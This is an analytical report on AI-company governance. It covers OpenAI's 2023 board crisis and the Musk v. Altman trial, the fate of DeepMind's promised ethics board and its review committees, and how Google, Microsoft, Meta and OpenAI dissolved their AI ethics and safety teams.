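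Board membership became a more personal issue in October 2023. Toner had co-written a research paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its competitor Anthropic. She later said that Altman responded by lying to other directors to push her off the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Her removal would have left three employees and two outsiders on the board. In March 2024 Altman said that he had believed a former director was harming the company and that he should have handled the situation with more grace and care, but he did not admit to lying.

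Toner made her accusation in a podcast interview, which is weaker evidence than a deposition, and she was describing a dispute about her own job. She also said the directors were already "talking pretty seriously" about dismissing Altman when he tried to remove her, so each side was considering how to remove someone on the other. A chief executive who tries to remove a critical director threatens the board's independence. He might see it as ordinary management if he thinks the director is damaging the company, and Toner's paper did give rivals something to quote.

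The directors' complaints went back further. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and colleagues noted that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". Zilis said the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of notice. Zilis was close to Musk, so she had a reason to help his case, but her account agrees with Toner's, and Toner had no obvious stake in his winning.

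Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after the crisis, thought the complaint was exaggerated. They pointed out in 2024 that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. By their argument, the directors had not missed a new and dangerous system. This is a fair point about the risk of the launch, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about oversight, because directors who hear about a release afterwards cannot judge whether it deserved their attention.

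### The vote and the revolt

The deadlock ended when Sutskever, one of the three employees, turned against Altman. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for around a year, according to Bloomberg Government. Toner said the process began with a conversation in which he told her about them.

Sutskever then wrote a memo of about 50 pages for the three outside directors, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that he had already discussed the subject with them, and that either D'Angelo or all three directors had asked him for supporting screenshots.

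The memo was written at the time, so it is good evidence of what the directors had in front of them when they voted, but weaker evidence of what Altman had done. Sutskever was building a case, and he testified that most of the screenshots came from Murati, so much of his material was second-hand. Murati's complaints and Sutskever's memo are therefore not independent sources, even though both appear in the court record.

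On 17 November Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to dismiss Altman. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. In their public statement they gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and no examples. They appointed Murati as interim chief executive. She had told them about her problems with Altman but seems not to have expected them to dismiss him.

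The directors had the legal power to do all this, but they had not secured the support of the people affected by the decision. Most employees learned of it from the announcement. Many were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have made the shares nearly worthless. Altman's friends and investors spent the weekend arguing for his return. On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch.

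Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, which made resigning much less risky for them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and brought Altman and Brockman back. Sutskever signed it too, days after voting to dismiss Altman.

The letter is strong evidence that the directors had lost the staff's support, but it says less about why people signed. Some admired Altman, some feared for their shares, and some may simply have wanted the company to survive. Murati's testimony shows that a person could believe the accusations and still oppose the dismissal. She said that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she wanted Altman back because the directors had not followed a process that people could trust. Her messages from the time are consistent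 with this. When Altman asked her whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad". Fortune (2026) describes the exchange as one of the best-known exhibits of the trial.

Microsoft had no seat or vote on the board. Its influence came from the money and computing power that OpenAI needed and from the job offers that made the staff's threat believable. Zilis testified that she was alarmed by Nadella's remark that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control. Microsoft's lawyers argued the opposite at the trial, repeatedly asking witnesses to confirm that Microsoft had not been present at the events they described.

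OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return late on 21 November. McCauley, Sutskever and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a member. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not, at first, to the board. The new board promised an independent review of what had happened, and Microsoft gained a non-voting board observer.

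### How much did co-option rise?

Co-option, the share of a board's directors who joined after the chief executive took office, gives a rough measure of the change. Altman became chief executive in 2019. He, Brockman, D'Angelo, Hoffman, McCauley and Sutskever were already directors when OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March of that year. Zilis joined in 2020, and Hurd and Toner in 2021. In March 2024 OpenAI added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman also returned to the board that month.

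The figures in this table are arithmetic from those dates and do not come from a published study.

| Date | Directors | Joined after Altman became chief executive | Co-option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 9 | Hurd, Toner, Zilis | 3 ÷ 9 = 0.33 |
| 16 November 2023 | 6 | Toner | 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17 |
| End of November 2023 | 3 | Summers, Taylor | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| March 2024 | 7 | Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Simo, Summers, Taylor | 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71 |

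Co-option thus rose about fourfold between the period just before the crisis and March 2024. The exact figure depends on how Altman is counted, but every method shows a rise. The table counts him as a director from before 2019. If his return in March 2024 makes him a new director, the last figure becomes 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86. Leaving him out gives 0.20 before the crisis and 0.83 afterwards. A defender of the new board could also argue that Altman's time in office began again in November 2023. Only Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo joined after that, which gives 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43.

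Judged by the number of independent directors, oversight appeared to improve over the same period. Three of the six directors were outsiders in November 2023, compared with six of the seven in March 2024. But outsiders who had joined the board before Altman became chief executive went from two of six directors to one of seven, because only D'Angelo remained.

The formula can't establish that Altman chose his own supervisors, because it ignores who proposed each director. The old directors negotiated with his side for days and held out for successors they could accept, so Altman did not simply pick Taylor and Summers. But the staff's letter had named Taylor as a suitable director, and the supporters of Altman's return therefore got one of the people they had asked for. The board formed by this compromise chose the three new directors of March 2024.

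Appointment dates are also a poor guide to how directors vote. Toner was the only co-opted director in November 2023, and she voted to dismiss Altman. Brockman had been on the board from the start and was Altman's closest ally. Sutskever, who was neither an outsider nor co-opted, changed sides twice. Coles and colleagues found only a tendency, which is little help in predicting how a board of only six will vote.

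Their result on dismissals also concerned chief executives whose companies' shares had done badly. OpenAI was growing faster than almost any company in history when its directors dismissed Altman, and the reason they gave was that he had misled them.

A better test would be how the new directors voted when Altman and the safety staff disagreed, but no such record is public. Their main published decision about him came in March 2024, when they expressed full confidence in his leadership based on a review that two of them had overseen.

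### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to examine the dismissal. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and examined more than 30,000 documents. The published conclusions were as follows:

- A breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman led to the dismissal.
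- The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners.
- The directors acted quickly, without warning key people, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.
- They believed that they were solving a management problem and did not expect to destabilise the company.
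- They had broad discretion to dismiss Altman and acted within it, but his conduct did not make his removal necessary.

WilmerHale's conclusions did not fully clear Altman, although his supporters saw them that way. The firm accepted that the directors had lost trust in him and were entitled to act on it. It found that his conduct did not require his removal, but left open whether that conduct was good or whether another board could reasonably have dismissed him.

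The second conclusion appears to contradict the testimony about the DSB. Both can be true if the directors did not think any particular model was dangerous but no longer believed what Altman told them, including about safety reviews. Toner gave a similar explanation. According to Hetzner, she denied that a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors and said that after years of misleading explanations "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

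Directors who can't trust what the chief executive and the reviewers report can't oversee safety, even when every current product is harmless. The board's loss of trust was therefore a safety problem, although WilmerHale's summary lists the two separately.

Outsiders cannot check the firm's reasoning because OpenAI published a summary but not the evidence. Taylor and Summers had played no part in the old quarrel, which was a reason to put them in charge. But they had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he deserved dismissal would have reopened the crisis. Zilis told the court that her greatest concern was that the investigators had not, in her view, told the public what really happened.

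### Who defeated whom?

Critics of OpenAI say product leadership defeated oversight in 2023. Microsoft tested a model without waiting for the DSB, Altman gave the directors and Murati false information about reviews, and the directors lost their seats when they used their one serious power. In a 2024 article that Hetzner quotes, McCauley and Toner concluded more generally that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

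The opposing account is that a small group with strong views on AI risk misused the board. McCauley and Toner both had links to effective altruism. The directors worked in secret, relied heavily on one executive's memo, did not let Altman answer it, and nearly destroyed the organisation they were responsible for. Sutskever testified that in the days after the dismissal the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a competitor whose caution Toner had praised in her paper, would have taken over the leadership of OpenAI.

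This account is persuasive about the process. WilmerHale criticised the same failings, and so did Murati, who had no reason to protect Altman. The account is much weaker about the motive. D'Angelo had no prominent role in effective altruism and Sutskever had helped to build the products, so neither seems a likely member of a faction that wanted to stop OpenAI's work. The four also seem to have acted together for only a few weeks. They said they acted because of concerns about Altman's honesty, and several people have since supported this in sworn testimony.

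Altman gave his own account in court on 12 May 2026. He rejected the idea that he and Microsoft had stolen a charity, saying it was difficult "to even wrap my head around that framing" (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). He argued that OpenAI could only raise the money it needed through a for-profit structure. Musk's lawyers confronted him with statements by Murati, Sutskever and Toner about his honesty. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) presents his testimony mainly as a defence against Musk's charge.

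Altman testified under oath, as his critics did, but he had more at stake than any of them because Musk was asking the court to remove him from his job. Altman's argument about money also doesn't address what he told his directors. OpenAI may have needed billions of dollars from investors, but he could still have told the directors which models the DSB had reviewed.

Taylor and Summers wrote in 2024 that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. That may well be true, but Altman had just survived a dismissal for lack of candour and had every reason to be careful with his new directors, so their experience is weak evidence of how he treated the old ones. According to Eastern Eye, Murati, who stayed until 2024, testified that Altman went on leading as he had before.

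It is harder to tell whether the new board was captured. Control of its membership shifted towards the people it was meant to check, because Altman's staff and OpenAI's largest investor forced out three of the directors who had voted against him. But Altman did not gain a board majority of loyal employees, and he had no seat himself for more than three months. Nothing public shows who set the new board's agenda or what its members learned about safety reviews. The crisis removed an independent majority that had been willing to confront the chief executive, but the evidence doesn't show that an obedient majority replaced it.

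The old directors could dismiss Altman by four votes to two, but they couldn't run OpenAI without its staff and Microsoft's computers, so their power depended on people who had no vote. They published only one vague sentence, so hundreds of people had to decide whether to side with a leader they knew without being able to assess the accusation against him. If the directors had explained their reasons and given examples, some employees might have supported them.

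### The outcome of Musk v. Altman

The trial settled very little of this. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of discussion, a nine-member jury unanimously decided that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026).

Musk sued in 2024, and the law sets a time limit for each type of claim. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third. The jury found that any harm to Musk had occurred before those dates. The dates all precede the test in India, the launch of ChatGPT and Altman's dismissal, so the jurors could reach their verdict without deciding whether the witnesses were right about any of these events.

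The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties as a charity, or whether Musk had behaved improperly, as OpenAI argued in its defence, by trying to hire OpenAI's employees for a rival AI business.

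Even a ruling on those questions would not have settled the dispute about oversight. Musk claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit at someone else's expense without a legal right to it. He did not ask the court to decide whether the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo or whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman. His lawyers used those events to attack Altman's credibility. OpenAI's victory is therefore no evidence that Murati, McCauley or Toner was wrong, and we can't infer that a court believed them from how long they testified.

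Musk said after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. His company xAI has also brought an appeal there against OpenAI, in a separate trade secrets case. An appeal in *Musk v. Altman* might succeed only on the time limits, and another jury would then have to hear the witnesses before anyone ruled on the rest of the case.

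## What became of the ethics board promised to DeepMind?

Google bought all of DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014, which gave it a much stronger position there than Microsoft had at OpenAI. As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Journalists have traced one meeting of the board, in 2015. DeepMind's founders then spent years asking for a legally separate structure, until talks with Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended in 2021.

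Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could do intellectual work at least as well as a person. They thought nobody should control such a program without supervision, and they worried about corporate owners in particular.

### What Google agreed to

*Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) first reported the board, citing unnamed sources, on 26 January 2014, the day of the acquisition. According to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, nobody confirmed the board's existence when the companies announced the deal, but senior people at DeepMind publicly confirmed it in later years.

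Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, gave the clearest account on the record. He told the Guardian that Google had not made the best financial offer and that DeepMind chose it partly because it promised a "neutral ethics and safety board" to oversee the company's work. Tallinn said he had not been privy to the negotiations, so his statement is good evidence of what people around DeepMind expected but weaker evidence of what the contract said. *Genius Makers* (2021), a book by the New York Times reporter Cade Metz, describes a second condition, a ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology.

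The contract became public five years after the sale. In *DeepMind and Google*, an article for the Economist's magazine 1843, Hodson reported that it was called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement and that senior barristers in London had drafted it. If DeepMind ever created AGI, the agreement would put the core technology under the control of a panel called the Ethics Board. Google could not take over DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. This power would be stronger than a veto over releases, because the board would decide what happened to the company's most valuable asset.

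These details came from one person familiar with the transaction. Another unnamed source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days". 9to5Google later reported that the board would have "sole control" of any AGI, but it was repeating the 1843 article and is not a second source.

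If the founders did sit on the board, its purpose is less clear. They understood the technology and had reasons to resist their new owner, so they were well placed to stop Google from misusing DeepMind's inventions, but they would have been poor judges of whether DeepMind itself was taking too many risks. Tallinn's word "neutral" suggests a board that could do both.

### One meeting in 2015

DeepMind said very little about the board in public. The Guardian asked about it several times over three years and received one answer on the record. In January 2016 Hassabis said, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well." He called it an internal board that discussed confidential matters, and said its main purpose at that stage was to educate its members. A year later a spokesperson said that teaching experts from other fields about AI took a lot of time. DeepMind would not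 say who the members were, what they discussed or whether they had officially met.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written about the dangers of very capable AI, defended this silence. He told the Guardian that the board was meant to address long-term questions, so doing the work well probably mattered more than doing it quickly. That is a reasonable defence of a slow start but a less convincing reason to withhold the members' names, because outsiders could not tell a slow board from an inactive one.

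Metz and Parmy Olson, a journalist who wrote *Supremacy* (2024), place the 2015 meeting at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk was a natural choice for the founders. Hassabis had sought him out about two years after starting DeepMind and had lunch with him at SpaceX, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023). Olson told Hendrix (2024), in *The Race for AI Supremacy*, that Musk was one of DeepMind's first investors and once tried to buy it with Tesla shares.

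Metz and Olson both report that the board did not meet again. The simplest explanation is that Musk had a conflict of interest. In December 2015 he helped found OpenAI, partly because Google had bought DeepMind, and he could hardly keep receiving confidential briefings from a company he now wanted to compete with. But this explains only the loss of one member. Google and DeepMind could have replaced him and called another meeting.

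If they are right, the board had already held its last meeting when Hassabis said that it was progressing well. He may have expected it to continue. That explains the spokesperson's 2017 answer less well, because more than a year had passed by then.

Hodson's article seems to contradict the two authors, since it describes the board in 2019 as an existing body with solid legal backing. Both accounts can be true if the contract remained in force but nobody called meetings. A board that takes control only when AGI arrives has no decisions to make before then. The board would be an example of what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

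### The reviewers of DeepMind Health

DeepMind was more open about a second board. In February 2016 it set up DeepMind Health, a division led by Suleyman. Its first product was Streams, an app to warn hospital doctors when a patient was at risk of acute kidney injury. The work required medical records, so Suleyman appointed a panel of independent reviewers from British medicine, technology and public life. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, led the panel, which included Richard Horton, the editor of the Lancet.

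The reviewers first met in June 2016. They planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. Suleyman said DeepMind would not pay them or bind them by contract, and that they could speak publicly about what they found. They could only advise, but their freedom to publish gave them some influence that members of a secret board would not have had.

The panel published reports in 2017 and 2018. In the second, it warned that DeepMind Health could gain too much market power and asked the company to explain its business model and its links with Alphabet.

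The division's worst scandal began before the panel first met. The Royal Free hospital in London began sharing patient records with DeepMind in 2015. In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that the hospital had illegally given DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records (Fortune, 2019).

Several people told Hodson that one reviewer, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give the reviewers the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman reportedly scoffed. DeepMind had "no recollection" of this. Huppert thought the panel was more radical than Bracken allowed, because its members had no duty of confidentiality. Both had a point, since the reviewers could criticise a plan in public, which non-executive directors usually can't do, but unlike directors they couldn't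 vote on it.

Neither power would have been much use in November 2018, when Google announced a new division, Google Health, and the companies said five days later that the Streams team would join it. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. This detail is unusually reliable because it comes from documents that public hospitals had to release under freedom of information law. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google's products. DeepMind argued that the promise still held because contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent and Google could not use the data for other services.

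Suleyman lost the day-to-day running of the unit, and DeepMind closed the panel. The DeepMind division it had reviewed no longer existed, and its members could not require Google to let them review the new one. This was a dissolution, and it also shows how a safety body can depend on one patron, because Suleyman had given the reviewers their access and they lost it when he lost the division.

### The negotiations over independence

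Meanwhile, the founders tried to change who controlled DeepMind as a whole. Three journalists have told this story at length, each emphasising different parts.

Olson told Hendrix that DeepMind planned a new organisation, a "global interest corporation" similar to a charity or a United Nations agency, under an ethics board of eminent people. The company approached Barack Obama and Al Gore, and some of the people it contacted agreed to serve.

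According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, reports that Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, an investor who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, to pledge $1 billion towards separating DeepMind from Google. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree.

Metz's book came out in March 2021, a few weeks before the talks ended, so it could not cover their outcome. In a later New York Times article, he and his colleagues reported that DeepMind tried to leave Google in 2017, and that Google responded by offering the founders and their staff higher pay and more shares. If that is right, Google offered money when the demand was about governance.

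The three accounts are compatible, since a plan to leave needs a legal form, a source of funds and an owner's consent. They differ more in how they explain the failure. Olson sees no "Machiavellian intent" in Hassabis. She thinks AI research had become so expensive that DeepMind could not break away from a large technology company. Mallaby mentions the less flattering "classic criticism" that Hassabis is so determined to win the race to AGI that it distorts DeepMind's mission, though Mallaby also considers this normal in a successful founder.

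DeepMind's accounts support Olson's explanation. The company lost £282 million in 2017, even after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. At about $1.30 to the pound, Hoffman's pledge would have covered losses of that size for less than three years, or for little more than two years if Alphabet had stopped buying those services. DeepMind would also have needed a new supply of computing power.

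The founders did have some bargaining power. Hodson describes how much DeepMind's value to Google depended on researchers loyal to Hassabis and on the good publicity they produced. These researchers could have followed him elsewhere, as OpenAI's staff later threatened to follow Sam Altman. Hassabis does not seem to have made such a threat in public, and an owner can refuse a request to leave as long as nobody actually leaves.

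Hassabis told his staff on a video call in April 2021 that the negotiations were over. The Wall Street Journal reported this a month later, citing people familiar with the matter, and Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes the main passages. The founders had asked for a structure used by nonprofit groups because they believed a single company should not control such powerful technology. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarises the same report and adds that the proposals had included a partial separation and that Alphabet ended the talks.

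Olson also wrote the Journal's report, so her book and the newspaper are not independent sources for these events. Mallaby's account of the lawyers and bankers is better corroboration.

On the same call, Hassabis said that an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The founders had obtained a contract to keep their most important technology out of Google's sole control, but Google's own managers would now judge how Google used it. If this board took over the task of the one promised in 2014, it duplicated that board with different members, and the change in who appointed them favoured Google.

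### The Institutional Review Committee and AlphaFold

DeepMind also had its own review body, the Institutional Review Committee (IRC). Schuett and colleagues mention that it oversaw the company's human rights policy. *How to use A.I. responsibly* (Kahn, 2022), which draws on interviews with several people at DeepMind, gives the best description of how the committee worked. The IRC met every two weeks. Its members were senior leaders who served in rotation, and the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, always chaired it.

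Kahn's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. An ethics researcher, Sasha Brown, worked alongside the scientists throughout the project, and the team made six formal presentations to the IRC. One question was whether the shapes of proteins from dangerous microbes could help someone build a biological weapon. The team concluded that easier methods already existed, that AlphaFold was not very good at predicting virus proteins, and that the benefits of publication far outweighed the added risk. DeepMind then published predictions for more than 200 million proteins in a free database.

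DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts through a consultancy that found them and hid each side's identity from the other. This removed much of the risk of co-optation, because an anonymous adviser has no seat or relationship with the company to protect. But the team often put one narrow question to a single expert. Someone who answers a question about virus proteins without knowing the product cannot object to the release as a whole or resign in protest.

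John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, called the process a safety net. He thought nearly all of the committee's recommendations were reasonable, and when he disagreed he came back with new evidence. Brown compared the IRC to a consultancy that helps a team during a project instead of judging it at the end. Kahn found that repeated contact also worked at the chip maker Intel, where engineers first treated ethics assessments as "box-ticking" but became more thoughtful after an internal council kept questioning them.

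This suggests that the IRC was connected to real work, which nobody has shown of the 2014 board. It is less clear whether the IRC could refuse a release that management wanted. AlphaFold was a relatively easy test, because DeepMind gave the predictions away and no commercial launch date depended on the committee's answer. The people who praised the IRC were its staff and a scientist whose project it had supported, and its chair was also a senior DeepMind executive.

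### The safety councils since 2023

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to speed up its AI research. In *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, Alba and Love (2023) describe the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind competitors. The new unit, Google DeepMind, became responsible for the models behind Google's products, so its reviewers faced commercial deadlines that the AlphaFold team had not faced.

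Google DeepMind has since described two senior safety bodies on its website. Ibrahim and Helen King, a vice-president, co-chair the Responsibility and Safety Council, which checks research and products against Google's AI principles. Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, which considers extreme risks from future systems. The February 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists both councils, along with a Google compliance council, as examples of bodies that may approve the response when a model comes close to a dangerous capability. It does not specify which of the three will decide.

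These descriptions identify the councils' leaders and general tasks, but they contain no full list of members, no minutes and no count of how often either council has delayed or refused a release. Outsiders know more about these councils than they did about the 2014 board, whose members DeepMind would not name, but they still cannot tell what happens when a council objects.

The leadership above the councils has changed too. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took charge. Hassabis, who had negotiated the original safeguards, no longer runs the unit they were supposed to protect, and Suleyman left Google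 in 2022. Kavukcuoglu may keep the councils as they are.

### Did Google absorb the oversight, or was the board unworkable?

The timing helps separate these two explanations. If Google's growing control had ended the original board, the board should have worked while Google left DeepMind alone. Hodson wrote in 2019 that Google had still not interfered much. But the board had stopped meeting by then, years before the merger with Google Brain and well before Google took over the health team.

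The board's design had obvious faults. Schuett and colleagues suggest judging an ethics board by its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. If Hodson's source is right about the contract, the DeepMind board had a strong legal structure. But its main responsibility was for a technology that did not exist. Its members included an investor who soon helped start a competitor and founders who would have to judge their own company. No account mentions a staff or a budget, and the outside experts still needed lessons in AI two years after the sale.

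The contract was also weaker than it looked, because Google owned DeepMind, the other party to it. DeepMind's managers could object, threaten to leave or talk to the press, but they could hardly have sued their only shareholder without its cooperation.

The health reviewers are a useful comparison because they also belonged to DeepMind, under the same parent company. Their panel had a definite subject, publicly named members and a schedule, and it produced reports that criticised DeepMind. It ended when Google reorganised the business. So even a workable body could fail at DeepMind, in this case because of the parent company's decision.

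So poor design better explains why the 2014 board stopped meeting, and Google's control better explains why nothing independent replaced it. The evidence for the first explanation is thinner. Google may have been glad to see the board lapse, or may have discouraged a second meeting, and letters between the two companies from late 2015 and 2016 could show that the founders wanted to continue and Google refused. The Review Agreement would show whether anyone other than Google and its subsidiary has the right to reconvene the board.

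## How are safety bodies dissolved, and where does their work go?

Nobody announced the end of DeepMind's first ethics board, which seems to have stopped meeting. Other companies have ended safety bodies more openly. Google closed an advisory council after a revolt over one of its members, Microsoft laid off the last members of an ethics team, and Meta and OpenAI moved the staff of several teams into other departments. The companies usually promised that the work would continue. To check this, an outsider needs to know who does the work now and whether anyone still combines the results.

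### A revolt over membership: Google's council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. It planned four meetings that year, on subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Besides Joanna Bryson and Kay Coles James, the eight members were:

- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state
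- De Kai, a computer scientist
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information
- Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company

Acquisti resigned on 30 March, saying he did not think the council was the right forum for his work on fairness and rights. Google employees published their petition against James two days later. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement and before the council had ever met, Google told the news site Vox that the council could not work as intended and that the company was "going back to the drawing board".

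The petitioners thought diversity of opinion was the wrong test for an ethics panel. AI systems can misidentify transgender people or help authorities track immigrants, and James had opposed legal protections for both groups. They also believed a seat on the council would give her views Google's prestige. Some critics objected to Gibbens as well, because staff protests had led Google to give up a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage a year earlier.

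The council's defenders pointed out that Google's products affect conservatives too, and that one adviser in eight could not impose anything on the company. James complained in the Washington Post that employees had attacked her character instead of talking to her. Floridi called James's appointment a grave error but did not resign.

The petitioners had asked Google to remove only James, but Google closed the whole eight-member council. Dismissing her would have angered conservative politicians, who already accused the company of bias, and keeping her would have prolonged the dispute with the staff. Closing the council avoided both problems, and it was easy because Google had set the council up with only an announcement. The council had not yet seen any of Google's plans, so it left no work for anyone to take over. Google said that it would find other ways to get outside opinions, and its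 employees went on reviewing products internally. By contrast, members of the ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, later resigned over a plan they had seen.

### A team cut in two steps: Microsoft

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped engineers apply the company's responsible AI principles when designing products. In March 2023, the technology journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported that Microsoft had dissolved the team, citing former members and a recording of a staff meeting.

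The team had about 30 members in 2020. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them to other groups, leaving seven. John Montgomery, the vice-president who announced the change, told the team that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. When a member asked him to reconsider, he refused, but said the work was evolving rather than going away, because product teams would do more of it themselves. Five months later Microsoft dismissed the remaining seven during a round of 10,000 job cuts.

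The recording is unusually direct evidence of a motive, because Montgomery was explaining the decision to the people it affected rather than to the press. It doesn't prove that he was insincere about product teams, since a manager can want faster launches and also believe that a central team is a poor way to make them safe.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in product teams. Former members of Ethics and Society answered that engineers often didn't know how to apply the office's principles, and that the Ethics and Society team's job had been to show them. If they were right, Microsoft kept the rules but lost some of the people who helped product teams apply them.

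### Teams dispersed: Meta and OpenAI

Meta ended its Responsible AI team, formed in 2019, by reassigning its members rather than dismissing them. The Information, a technology news site, reported in November 2023 that most would join the group that built Meta's generative AI products and others would work on AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI and that the staff would keep supporting this work across the company.

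Meta's team was already weak before it was dispersed. Business Insider had reported that it had little autonomy and had to negotiate with many departments before it could act, and that earlier layoffs had badly depleted it. Dispersing it may therefore have changed Meta's decisions less than the headlines suggested. But members who had tried to check the generative AI products from outside the product teams now worked for the people building them.

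OpenAI ended three teams in less than two years. It set up one of them, the Superalignment team, in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply into its other research.

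Leike gave a less reassuring account. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his criticism of the company's safety culture the same day he made it. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, Fortune later found that the team had never received the computing power it was promised. Management had therefore limited the team's work well before dissolving it.

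Some staff left the company instead of moving to another team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained. He did not think the departures were coordinated and described them as people "individually giving up". The count is one critic's estimate and covers more than the Superalignment team. Even so, it illustrates a problem with promises to integrate a team, since a company can reassign tasks but the people who know how to do them may resign.

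The AGI Readiness team studied whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI. Its head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, partly because of limits on what he could publish, and OpenAI divided up the team. The team's economic research moved to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, but Brundage did not specify where the other staff were going (Fortune, 2024). He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would not dispute this.

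The Mission Alignment team was smaller and had a different purpose. OpenAI created it in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven members to other teams and made its head, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam resigned in July 2026.

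| Body | Size | Life span | Reason the company gave | Where the members went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's advisory council | 8 | 26 March to 4 April 2019 | It could not work as intended | Back to their own careers; one had already resigned |
| Microsoft's Ethics and Society | About 30 in 2020, 7 at the end | Ended March 2023 | Product teams would do more of the work | Most to other groups in 2022; Microsoft dismissed the last 7 |
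| Meta's Responsible AI | Unclear | 2019 to November 2023 | Staff would support responsible AI across the company | Generative AI products and AI infrastructure |
| OpenAI's Superalignment | Unclear | July 2023 to May 2024 | Closer integration with other research | Other research teams; both leaders left |
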